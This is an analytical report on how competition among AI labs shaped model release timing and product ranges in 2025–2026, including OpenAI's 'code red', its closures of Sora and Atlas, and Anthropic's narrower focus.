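| 9–12 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic); Muse Ember (Meta); general release of Gemini 4 Carbon, then Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | TecAdmin, ETV Bharat |
| 17–18 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI); Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | TecAdmin |

### How often launches would coincide by chance

Suppose four labs each launch a model every 42 days, independently of one another. When one lab launches, each of the other three has a 7 in 42, or 1/6, chance of launching within three and a half days before or after. The chance that none of them does is 5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6, or about 58%, so there is about a 42% chance that at least one does, even though the labs ignore each other's schedules.

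The chance rises if the labs launch more often or if the window is wider:

| Window around a launch | Each lab launches every 42 days | Each lab launches every 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7% | 10% |
| 7 days | 42% | 58% |
| 14 days | 70% | 88% |

Launching within a few days of a rival is therefore weak evidence of a reaction to it. Same-day launches are less common, but they also happen by chance. If four labs each launched every 42 days, they would produce about one same-day pair a year, or nearly two if they launched only on weekdays. The table of 2026 launches has three such pairs, on 5 February, 22 September and 9 November. Under these assumptions, the chance of at least three by mid-November is between 10% and 20%.

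Chance is a poorer explanation for the launches in the first days of September. If four labs each launched every 42 days, independently of one another, all four would launch within the same 72 hours in about 1% of years. The figure rises to about 6% if each launched every 28 days.

Labs can launch models close together without reacting to one another. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release by several weeks to build and test stronger protections, according to Rediff. Without that delay, Astra might have come out in August, well before the other three companies' models.

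Companies may also be working towards the same outside event. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both due to advertise during the Super Bowl, three days after their February launches. Each had a reason to release a new model by that weekend, whatever the other did. In the summer, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and Anthropic had to withdraw its best models until officials lifted an export control order. Both companies' top models then reached the public within about two weeks of each other.

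### The case of GPT-5.2

The best-documented case of a rival's launch moving a release date began when Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to focus the company on improving ChatGPT. Later that week, Warren reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 ‘code red’ response to Google is coming next week* that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but had brought the launch forward because of competitive pressure. His unnamed sources gave 9 December as the new target, and the model came out on 11 December. If the original plan was for December, as Warren reported, competition moved the launch by less than three weeks.

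OpenAI's executives disputed the link. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said the company had worked on the model for many months. Selected customers had also been testing it for several weeks, so a version must have existed before the code red.

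The claim about the model's age is convincing. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* gives GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025, more than two months before Google released Gemini 3, and OpenAI could not have trained such a model from scratch in ten days. But a company can choose when to release a finished model, so GPT-5.2's long development is compatible with Warren's account. Only Simo's remark about the week contradicts him, and she had a reason to avoid suggesting that OpenAI had rushed.

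Bellan (2025) relayed reports in *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* that some employees had asked for GPT-5.2 to be released later. If they did, OpenAI's management chose the date despite their objection, which fits Warren's account better than Simo's.

The gaps between OpenAI's releases also fit the idea that rivals' launches bring release dates forward. Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration* dates GPT-5 to 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.1 to 12 November, 97 days later. GPT-5.2 followed after only 29 days. However, a single short gap could have many causes, and Warren himself wrote that OpenAI's dates often shift because of development problems or a lack of server capacity.

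Based on the evidence, Google's launch probably made OpenAI release a nearly finished model days or weeks sooner, but it didn't cause OpenAI to build it.

### Getting in first

A company that knows a rival's launch date can try to launch first. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 on a Thursday. Elon Musk then said that SpaceXAI would release Grok 4.5 on Wednesday, the day before, and described it as comparable to Anthropic's Opus models but faster and cheaper.

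Musk's stated reason was good feedback from customers who had tested the model. That may well be true, and a model that customers were already testing was probably close to release. The order of the announcements suggests that OpenAI's date influenced his choice of day, but nobody has published an earlier SpaceXAI schedule to compare it with.

The February launches, which came minutes apart, are harder to interpret. Deep News' *AI Programming Battle Ignites as OpenAI and Anthropic Simultaneously Launch New Models* described OpenAI's release as timed to coincide with Anthropic's. If so, OpenAI knew Anthropic's plans or had its own announcement ready to publish at short notice. But a company can adjust the hour of a launch without changing the day or cutting any work short.

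### Answering a launch

Spending figures in The Straits Times show why Anthropic wanted to counter GPT-6 Astra in the days before releasing Claude Opus 5.5. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending that the expense platform Ramp tracked, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to different models, users had just spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

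One person familiar with the discussions said that Anthropic was still evaluating the safety of its next model while deciding whether to release it, so the company seems to have had some choice about the date only days before the launch. But some of its investors doubted that Astra was a serious threat, because large businesses take a long time to change suppliers.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna within hours of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The two models, which followed Astra by 19 days, are cheaper, faster versions of it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. OpenAI must have prepared them before it saw Anthropic's announcement, so at most it could have used that announcement to decide when to publish its own.

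After a rival's launch, a company can change how it presents a model more quickly than it can change the model itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it compared the model with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released eight days earlier. OpenAI claimed that Astra scored 5.5 points higher on a test of professional tasks at 5% of the cost, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). The comparison left out nine tasks on which Anthropic's system had switched to a backup model.

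OpenAI also charged the same as Anthropic per unit of text, which was 20% less than it had charged for GPT-6 Astra. Eight days is long enough to run a test and change a price list, but the matching prices don't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic's.

### Releasing a smaller update

A lab that can't finish a major model in time to answer a rival can release a smaller improvement instead. This is easier for a company with several models in development. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that OpenAI's executives said they had several in development when they denied that GPT-5.2 was a response to Gemini 3. They offered this as evidence that they hadn't rushed out a response, but it also means that OpenAI could choose which model to release next and when.

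Small updates can be worth releasing. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) argues that new models are usually incremental improvements, but occasionally one makes something work that didn't before. His example is Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which made coding tools reliable enough for everyday use in November 2025.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, barely a month after its previous model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic unveils new flagship AI model that’s better at coding* called the release an attempt to stay ahead of OpenAI and Google. That was the reporter's interpretation, and the article cites nobody at Anthropic who said a rival affected the date.

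Google kept releasing small models while its large one was late. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June 2026, but Google never released it. That year it did release several smaller Flash models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash in early September. These gave customers something new, but the lack of a new flagship still left Google behind Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Standard's *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*.

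Competition evidently did not force Google to release Gemini 3.5 Pro on time. Google reorganised Google DeepMind during those months and several leaders of the Gemini project left, so the company may have been unable to finish a model good enough to sell.

### Announcing a model before most people can use it

A company can also respond to rivals by announcing a model before releasing it. On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but gave access only to selected cybersecurity partners and set no date for public release. A spokesperson said it was comparable to OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus on important coding and cybersecurity tests. Google could therefore claim to have caught up before most customers could test the model themselves.

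Google did the same with its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon. On 28 October it gave access first to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, and promised everyone else access "as soon as possible", according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026). It released the model generally 13 days later, one day after Anthropic launched Fable 5.2.

Limited access also has uses besides publicity. Both models were strong at cybersecurity, so giving defenders early access could help them fix weaknesses before attackers had the same tools. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing. It gave no reason for the restriction when it announced Carbon, so outsiders can't tell how much it was responding to competitors.

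### Other reasons for the fast pace

AI now does part of the work of building AI. Altman said in February that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped build itself and that this had greatly sped up OpenAI's releases. He was promoting the model and gave no figures, but his claim is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and with the large share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. If engineers can finish a model in half the time, a lab can release more often without cutting any stage short.

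More compute also helps, because a lab with enough chips can train several models at once. Its effect on release dates is less direct, because serving a popular new model also takes many chips. Warren lists server capacity among the things that can delay OpenAI's releases. None of the release counts separates the effect of extra chips from that of better software.

Training methods also affect release dates. Developers can improve a model through further post-training, or make smaller versions of a large one, without repeating the whole training process. Cheaper versions of GPT-6 Astra, for example, came out soon after the original. But a quick update can also involve changes to pre-training. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 included such improvements, even though it came out only a month after GPT-5.1.

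These changes explain how labs can release models so often, and customers' quick moves to newer models give them a reason to. Vercel, which gives software developers access to many labs' models through one service, found that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). A lab that waited three months between models would lose much of this business to rivals.

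Vercel's customers can switch models unusually easily, so its figures probably overstate how fast a bank or hospital would switch. The half-life is also short partly because labs release new models so often, and developers leave a model when a newer one appears. If every lab released half as often, each model would probably stay in use longer, and a lab would lose less by delaying a release.

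## Why labs launch many kinds of product

A lab can respond to a rival with a new product as well as a new model. The model behind a public chatbot can also power a coding agent, a program that does software work in several steps with little supervision. It can power an office agent too, which works the same way on reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Labs have also built browsers, video apps and shopping tools, and OpenAI plans to sell devices.

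### What each lab offers

The table gives launch dates up to December 2026. A dash means only that there is no clear launch date to give.

| Product | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | Bard, March 2023 (now Gemini) | Meta AI, September 2023 | Grok, November 2023 |
| Coding agent | Codex, May 2025 | Claude Code, February 2025 | Jules, May 2025 | – | – |
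| Office agent | ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Gemini Enterprise, October 2025 | – | – |
| Browser | Atlas, October 2025 (since ended) | Extension for Chrome only, August 2025 | Chrome, 2008; Gemini added in 2025 | – | – |
| Video | Sora app, September 2025 (closed March 2026) | None | Flow, May 2025 | Vibes, September 2025 | Grok Imagine, August 2025 |
| Shopping | Instant Checkout, September 2025 (ended March 2026) | None | AI checkout, November 2025 | Facebook Shops, 2020 | – |
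| Advertising | ChatGPT ads, early 2026 | None | Search ads, 2000 | Facebook Ads, 2007 | Ads on X, which it bought in March 2025 |
| Health | Health in ChatGPT, July 2026 | Claude for Healthcare, January 2026 | Fitbit health coach, October 2025 (preview) | – | – |
| Devices | **Planned**, 2027 | – | Pixel phones, 2016 | Ray-Ban Meta glasses, 2023 | – |
| Robotics | Research restarted January 2025; no product | – | Gemini Robotics models, March 2025 | **Planned**, according to 2025 reports | – |

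Google and OpenAI have an entry in every row, but Google had search advertising, Chrome and Pixel phones years before ChatGPT existed and later added AI to them. OpenAI had none of these businesses when it released ChatGPT, and most of its other entries date from 2025 and 2026.

Anthropic chose not to build image generators, browsers or shopping tools, according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*.

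### OpenAI's launches in 2025

In February 2025, Altman wrote that he wanted to do a "much better job simplifying our product offerings", Fortune (2025) reported. By the end of October, OpenAI had added a video app, a browser and a checkout service, and announced several other projects.

The Sora app let people make realistic videos from a written prompt and share them in a feed. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) described Sora as a challenge to Meta and TikTok, so OpenAI was competing for the time people spend on social media. Sora briefly topped Apple's App Store chart. Its audience peaked at about a million users and then fell by more than half, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* (Rumage, 2026).

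OpenAI built Atlas, a browser that includes ChatGPT, to compete with Google. *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* (Oreskovic, 2025) described the aim as making ChatGPT people's starting point online. OpenAI offered a week of higher ChatGPT usage limits to anyone who made Atlas their default browser.

Instant Checkout let people buy from Etsy sellers, Shopify merchants and Walmart without leaving ChatGPT. That gave them less reason to start on Google or Amazon. But handling retailers' transactions was harder than OpenAI expected, and the company dropped the feature after six months.

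The device project is a longer and more expensive bet. OpenAI bought io, a start-up founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion and is working on about five devices, according to Finance.ua's Russian-language report *OpenAI готовит собственную экосистему ИИ-устройств вокруг ChatGPT*. The first will probably be a smart speaker with a camera, planned for release in early 2027, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). Gangwar's *Not just one* (2026) reported that Brockman said in July 2026 that a "family of devices" was coming soon but gave no date. These devices would compete with Apple and Google. Apple has sued OpenAI over alleged theft of trade secrets, and the lawsuit could delay their release.

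OpenAI also announced a jobs platform, planned for mid-2026, that would match employers with workers who can use AI. LinkedIn is strong in that market. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to other companies' apps, such as Spotify and Zillow, and launched Pulse, which sends users updates based on their past chats. It also restarted its robotics team, which spent the next year teaching a robotic arm to do chores such as folding laundry.

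### Not knowing what will sell

AI companies still have trouble predicting which products people will pay for. OpenAI's first commercial product, in 2020, gave developers and businesses access to its models, and ChatGPT's huge success with the public two years later was unexpected (Tech Brew, *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one*). Coding agents have since sold very well, but the labs are still looking for a much bigger market beyond coding, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026).

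Altman compared OpenAI's approach in 2025 to "betting on a series of startups", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*. The columnist Gorsky defended the approach, arguing that a company can't focus if it doesn't know what to focus on.

An example with invented numbers shows when launching many products improves a lab's chance of success. If each product has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, ten products give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But products that share chips, engineers and managers can weaken one another. If spreading the effort cuts each product's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one success falls to 26%. At 1% each, it falls to about 10%, no better than launching a single product with a 10% chance.

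Competition helps to explain why OpenAI tried so many ideas at once, because it risked losing a market to whoever entered it first. A company without rivals would also have reason to experiment, since it would face the same uncertainty about which ideas would work, but it could try them one after another.

### Matching a rival's product

A lab may copy a rival's product mainly to keep its own customers. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work in July 2026, six months after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI unveils long-awaited ‘super app’ as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies* called it a direct answer to Cowork. Both products let people who don't write code use a coding agent's abilities.

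OpenAI also said it designed ChatGPT Work with people in mind who used Codex for work other than software development. More than 5 million people were using Codex each week, over 1 million of them for such work, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI「ChatGPT Work」発表 コーディングから一般業務へ広がるAIエージェント競争* (2026).

The two explanations are compatible, since a rival's success and a company's own usage figures can both point to the same market. OpenAI already had agents, including Operator and Deep Research, so it didn't get the general idea from Anthropic's Cowork. Cowork more likely affected how urgently OpenAI worked on its own product and how it sold that product.

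### Owning the route to the user

People reach ChatGPT through browsers and phones that other companies control, and some of those companies sell competing AI. Google makes Chrome and Android, so it can promote Gemini to their users and could also change the terms on which OpenAI reaches them.

OpenAI was interested in solving this problem well before it released Atlas. Nick Turley, one of its executives, testified in Google's antitrust trial that OpenAI would be interested in buying Chrome, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Enters Browser Market with Launch of ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) gives a different reason for a browser, that people's work, tools and context come together there.

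The same concern applies to devices. *OpenAI 闢新戰場 拚軟硬整合*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, argued that OpenAI needs its own hardware because competitors control personal computers and phones, but doubted that OpenAI could change this. According to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *OpenAI chystá vlastní telefon a sestaví ho továrna, která vyrábí iPhony*, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo argues that OpenAI can offer a complete agent service only if it controls both the device and its operating system. Kuo and others have reported that OpenAI is developing a phone, but the company hasn't confirmed this.

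OpenAI may settle for less than full control of a device. In October 2026, Altman reportedly proposed that OpenAI and Samsung develop one together, according to Astera's Russian-language report *СМИ сообщили о предложении OpenAI разработать ИИ-устройство с Samsung*, which mentioned no signed agreement.

### Gathering usage data

A new product can teach a lab what people want from AI. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI needed feedback from real work to develop its technology further. For example, OpenAI learned from the Codex figures that a large group of office workers was using a tool meant for programmers.

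Data about one person can also improve the service for that person. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) notes that users could let Atlas remember key details of the pages they visited, which ChatGPT could then use to give better answers. ChatGPT Health likewise lets people connect their medical records and fitness apps. Users who have built up this history would lose more by switching to a rival, but that alone doesn't show that OpenAI launched either product to collect data.

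### Paying for compute

Every ChatGPT answer takes computing power, and advertising and shopping are ways to earn money from users who don't pay. OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* shows that the company extended its ads to 26 more countries on 21 October 2026 and introduced "Businesses in ChatGPT" on 10 November.

The need for revenue explains Sora less well. One person told the Wall Street Journal that the app was losing $1 million a day. A participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas?* suggested that OpenAI wanted to build a social network and later sell advertising on it. OpenAI closed the app after six months, so nobody can know whether this would have worked.

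### Persuading investors

A long list of products can also make a company look as if it has many ways to grow. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) described OpenAI's advertising tests as a move to impress potential investors. Where's Your Ed At's *What is OpenAI?*, a hostile blog post, argued that the company's many business lines hide its lack of a real product strategy.

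These are outsiders' interpretations, and neither passage cites an investor or executive who gave this as the reason for a launch. The motive is also hard to test because, before a stock market listing, a company might either add products to promise growth or close loss-making ones to look disciplined.

### What breadth costs

A company's products share its chips, engineers and managers. According to The Decoder, current and former OpenAI employees told the Wall Street Journal that managers often moved computing power between teams at short notice and that the strategy was sometimes hard to follow. The Sora team was part of the research department even though it was responsible for one of OpenAI's most prominent products.

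The chip time a product uses is easy to underestimate. Suppose a lab runs a video app and a coding agent on the same chips, at an invented price of $3 per chip per hour.

| | Video app | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours for one video or coding task | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Revenue from one video or coding task | $0.05 | $4 |
| Revenue per chip-hour | $0.50 | $8 |

If the lab gives the video app 2,000 chip-hours a day, the app earns $1,000 and costs $6,000, so it loses $5,000 a day. But if coding customers are waiting for capacity, the same chip-hours would earn $16,000 from them, a profit of $10,000. Running the video app then leaves the lab $15,000 a day worse off than serving those customers would, three times the loss in its accounts.

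The answer changes if the coding agent already serves everyone who wants it. If the lab has to pay for the spare chips anyway, using them for video and earning $1,000 a day is better than leaving them idle. Side projects therefore cost a lab with spare chips less than they cost a lab with a waiting list.

The lab might also accept a loss temporarily in the hope that the video app will grow. If coding customers are waiting, a 90-day trial costs 90 × $15,000 = $1.35 million. With a 5% chance of creating a business worth $30 million, the trial is worth $1.5 million on average, so it is barely worth running. If a rival would take half of that business, the trial is worth $750,000 and the lab should stop.

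OpenAI was short of chips in 2026. Brockman said in April that the company wouldn't have enough compute even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems. Sora's reported loss of $1 million a day was small compared with OpenAI's operating loss of about $118 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. Sora probably hurt OpenAI more by using chips that the company could have used for other work.

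A product costs less to support if it shares technology with a lab's other products. Brockman said that OpenAI kept investing in image generation because it runs on the same kind of model as ChatGPT, while Sora needed a separate line of research. OpenAI continued some of Sora's research for use in robotics.

Products can also help sell one another. The commentator Siegler noted that Simo said ChatGPT's fame gave OpenAI a "massive advantage" in selling Codex to businesses, and OpenAI often sells the two together. Grzybowski argued in the newsletter essay *OpenAI* that most of OpenAI's 2025 products had no such connection. Sora, for example, did little for ChatGPT, whereas an Apple Watch makes an iPhone more useful.

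Having several products can also confuse customers. OpenAI's agent mode, which operated websites on a user's behalf, reportedly lost most of its users because they didn't know what it was for.

### Anthropic's narrower start

Anthropic concentrated on coding and business software. Its revenue grew about thirtyfold, from $376 million in the first quarter of 2025, when it released Claude Code, to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Claude Code was a large part of its success, but the figures cover all of Anthropic's products and don't separate the effect of its focus from that of its models.

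This focus left the company with a smaller public audience. EMARKETER forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Gemini.

A company with few kinds of product is also vulnerable if sales in its main market weaken. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Meta and Microsoft, which had both become huge customers, have since pushed their staff towards coding tools built in-house. Daily use of OpenAI's Codex also rose tenfold in less than three months. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated in The Irish Times that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, though a seasonal lull may explain part of the drop.

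Anthropic has begun to add products, mostly ones close to its existing business. Cowork extends a coding agent's abilities to other office work. Claude Security, which the research firm Sacra described as in public beta, looks for weaknesses in customers' code. Anthropic can reuse much of what it built for Claude Code in both products and sell them to the same companies.

### Google's existing products

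Google can offer people AI without persuading them to install anything, because it has added Gemini to its search engine, office software and phones. Gemini's share of daily AI chatbot users worldwide rose from 9% to 25% in six months, according to Apptopia figures in EMARKETER's *OpenAI shifts product focus to business, productivity tools*. Google also released Gemini 3 during that time, so a better model may explain some of the rise.

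Grzybowski argued that Google, unlike OpenAI, can also afford failed experiments. A new AI feature may help protect Google's advertising profits even if nobody pays for it directly. Meta has a similar advantage with Facebook and Instagram, and xAI has a smaller one with X.

To match Google's range of products, OpenAI has to build each one and find an audience for it, while Google often needs only to add a button to something people already use.

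### Rivalry, ambition or money

Competition alone can't explain how many products a lab launches. Anthropic faced the same rivals as OpenAI but chose a much narrower range. It may even have focused on business software partly because OpenAI and Google already had so many consumer users.

The founders' ambitions explain some of OpenAI's projects better than competition does. Its researchers built a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube years before ChatGPT had any competitors. OpenAI began talking about hardware with Jony Ive in 2024, before Claude Code existed. It may now want a device partly to escape Apple's and Google's control, but it was interested in physical products before its current rivalry with Anthropic.

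Investors' money made this breadth possible. Without it, OpenAI could not have bought io and run Sora at a loss. But well-funded labs don't always launch many kinds of product. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held most of it, as Zvi pointed out, yet it had no browser, video app or shopping service.

This comparison is weaker for 2025, when OpenAI launched most of its new products. Anthropic made an operating loss of $8.06 billion that year on revenue of $4.59 billion, so it may have avoided expensive consumer products partly because it couldn't afford them.

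Another participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that OpenAI had turned to consumer products because progress in AI was stalling. This is unlikely, because OpenAI steadily released stronger models over the following year.

Competition explains the timing and purpose of particular products better than it explains why labs launch so many kinds. It probably sped up ChatGPT Work, and Google's control of Chrome gave OpenAI a clear reason to build Atlas. OpenAI's robotics work stems more from its own ambitions, while its device project stems from both ambition and competition. Competition can also make a company narrow its range, as OpenAI did in March 2026 when Anthropic was winning business customers.

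## How competition made OpenAI cut its product range

OpenAI cut back its product work twice within four months, and both times its executives told staff that competition was the reason. In December 2025 they cited Google, and OpenAI paused several new products to improve ChatGPT. In March 2026 they cited Anthropic, and OpenAI began closing products.

### The "code red" of December 2025

Google put Gemini 3 into its search engine on the day it released the model in November 2025. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT's lead was larger than these numbers suggest, because a monthly count includes people who use a product only once or twice a month. Even so, Altman warned staff in late November to expect "rough vibes" as Google recovered.

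On Monday, 1 December, he sent a second memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. According to Newsday, OpenAI would delay work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on Pulse, its personal assistant. Gizmodo reported that some employees would move temporarily to other teams.

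The memo was a response to existing problems with ChatGPT as well as to Google's success with Gemini 3, which made those problems more urgent. OpenAI ranks internal emergencies as yellow, orange or red, and it had already declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Users had complained that GPT-5, released in August, was colder than its predecessor and less helpful with simple tasks.

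Most of these details come from a leaked memo and unnamed people, but OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, discussed the code red publicly on 9 December. He called such alerts a common way for companies to force themselves to focus. "For a company that's doing a bazillion things, it's actually quite refreshing," he said (Nolan, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*, 2025). GPT-5.2 came out two days later, probably somewhat sooner than OpenAI had planned.

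Lightcap also said that OpenAI sold businesses ChatGPT for office staff and model access for developers, but lacked products in between, such as coding assistants that employees can direct and that draw on a company's own code. Nolan noted that Anthropic was already a favourite with software engineers because of its coding tools. OpenAI's management therefore knew about the gap in its products three months before it reorganised the company to address it.

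Google's own code red, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, expanded its product range. Google had no public chatbot at the time, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said the one it was developing still had too many problems to release. Google launched Bard less than four months after ChatGPT. OpenAI already had the most popular chatbot in 2025, so it responded to a stronger rival by protecting that product and postponing others.

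### Anthropic's gains and the "side quests"

The December memo delayed products but did not close any. The larger cuts followed a company-wide meeting in March 2026, where Fidji Simo told employees that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call". "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Quartz. Simo said OpenAI had to "nail productivity", especially for business customers, and was acting as if it were in another code red.

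Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025. By April 2026 it had passed $30 billion, while OpenAI's was $24 billion, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Much of Anthropic's growth came from selling coding tools, so OpenAI could see that businesses would pay for such tools and were buying them from a competitor.

Altman, Simo and Sarah Friar reviewed OpenAI's projects to see which were working. They decided to invest in Codex, the company's coding agent, and to combine several desktop products into one "super app". They also kept building advertising into ChatGPT.

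Simo's remarks are better evidence of competition's influence than launches that happen to fall close together. Simo, a senior executive, named the rival and the change she wanted because of it, and OpenAI then made that change. But she had a reason to stress the threat, since staff are more likely to accept losing their projects if they think the company is in danger.

Greg Brockman gave a different explanation in an interview with Kantrowitz. He denied that OpenAI was simply moving from consumers to businesses. He said the technology had matured, and OpenAI now needed to choose the most important uses and learn from how people applied AI to real work. That may explain why OpenAI wanted to focus, but Anthropic's rapid growth better explains why it did so that spring.

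### What OpenAI closed, merged and kept

OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its video app, the week after Simo's meeting. It also dropped its plan to move video generation into ChatGPT, Axios reported. The app stopped working on 26 April. OpenAI gave developers who used the underlying video model until 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

The closure also ended a deal with Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* quotes an anonymous source as saying that no money had changed hands. Although Disney would have received a stake in return, its investment equalled nearly three years of Sora's reported losses of $1 million a day, so OpenAI evidently had stronger reasons than those losses to close Sora.

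Some of these reasons had little to do with Anthropic, and OpenAI might have closed Sora even without a rival in coding. Sora's downloads had fallen 45% by January. Celebrities' estates had complained about unauthorised videos of the people they represented, and experts on fake videos had criticised the app. Closing it reduced OpenAI's legal risks before a stock market listing.

On the day it announced Sora's closure, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would help people browse for products but would stop handling their purchases. OpenAI was already having practical difficulties with retailers' transactions, so this decision is weak evidence that it was responding to pressure from Anthropic.

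The web browser Atlas lasted longer. According to Neowin's *OpenAI to merge Atlas browser, ChatGPT, and Codex*, Simo confirmed a plan to combine the three in a single desktop app so that OpenAI would have fewer products to develop. In July, OpenAI announced that the browser's last day would be 9 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) linked the shutdown to OpenAI's pursuit of Anthropic, but said the company was reorganising its work on browsing rather than abandoning it.

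OpenAI moved Atlas's ability to operate websites into ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed people who wanted help inside Chrome to a ChatGPT extension. This saved OpenAI the work of maintaining a browser but made it rely on Google's again, a dependence Atlas had offered a way to avoid.

According to Infobae's *Sam Altman explicó cómo OpenAI pasó de una etapa de incertidumbre* (2026), Altman later said that OpenAI had given up promising products, including Sora and Atlas, to concentrate its resources on models and computing capacity.

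eWeek concluded that OpenAI was narrowing its products but not its ambitions. The company cut products it was already supporting, but kept image generation and its advertising tests. It also continued several expensive long-term projects, including consumer devices, humanoid robots and its own chips, and considered connecting computers directly to the brain.

At the meeting where OpenAI told staff about Sora, it also moved oversight of safety from Altman to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, and gave security to Brockman, according to a report by The Information that Axios cited. Altman would spend more time raising money and securing data centres. The change shows what the chief executive considered the best use of his time, but it doesn't show that OpenAI did less safety work.

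### The part played by scarce compute

From the start, OpenAI gave compute as a reason for closing Sora. A spokesperson told Engadget that the decision came "as we focus and compute demand grows" (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*). Axios reported that the app was using a significant amount of computing power when every frontier lab was short of it. Neither report gave a number of chips, so outsiders can't calculate how much capacity the closure freed for Codex.

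OpenAI's success was partly responsible for the compute shortage. Brockman told Kantrowitz that compute was limited because people wanted to do so much with every model. He said better models were making it more painful to choose between projects, because each model made more worthwhile uses possible.

He also argued that limited chips made it hard to support Sora's separate line of research alongside the GPT models. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on one line, Brockman answered, "absolutely, yes".

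### Why rivalry first widened the range, then narrowed it

In 2025, OpenAI had reason to try many products because nobody knew what would sell, and a rival might enter a new market first. Anthropic's sales then showed some of what customers would pay for, so OpenAI had less reason to experiment and more reason to compete for those customers.

That alone would not have required OpenAI to close anything. Suppose a lab can rent chips for $3 an hour and expects a video app to earn $4 per chip-hour, counting future growth, so the app is worth running. A rival then shows that coding customers will pay $8 for the same chip-hour. If the lab can still rent as many chips as it wants at $3, it should offer both, since video still makes a profit of $1 per chip-hour. But if no more chips are available, each chip-hour used for video gives up $8 in coding revenue. The lab should then close the app, even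 though it would still earn $4 per chip-hour.

OpenAI was in the second situation in March 2026. Anthropic's sales showed where customers were spending, and OpenAI had too few chips to pursue everything. With plenty of chips, it could have responded by improving Codex and left Sora as it was.

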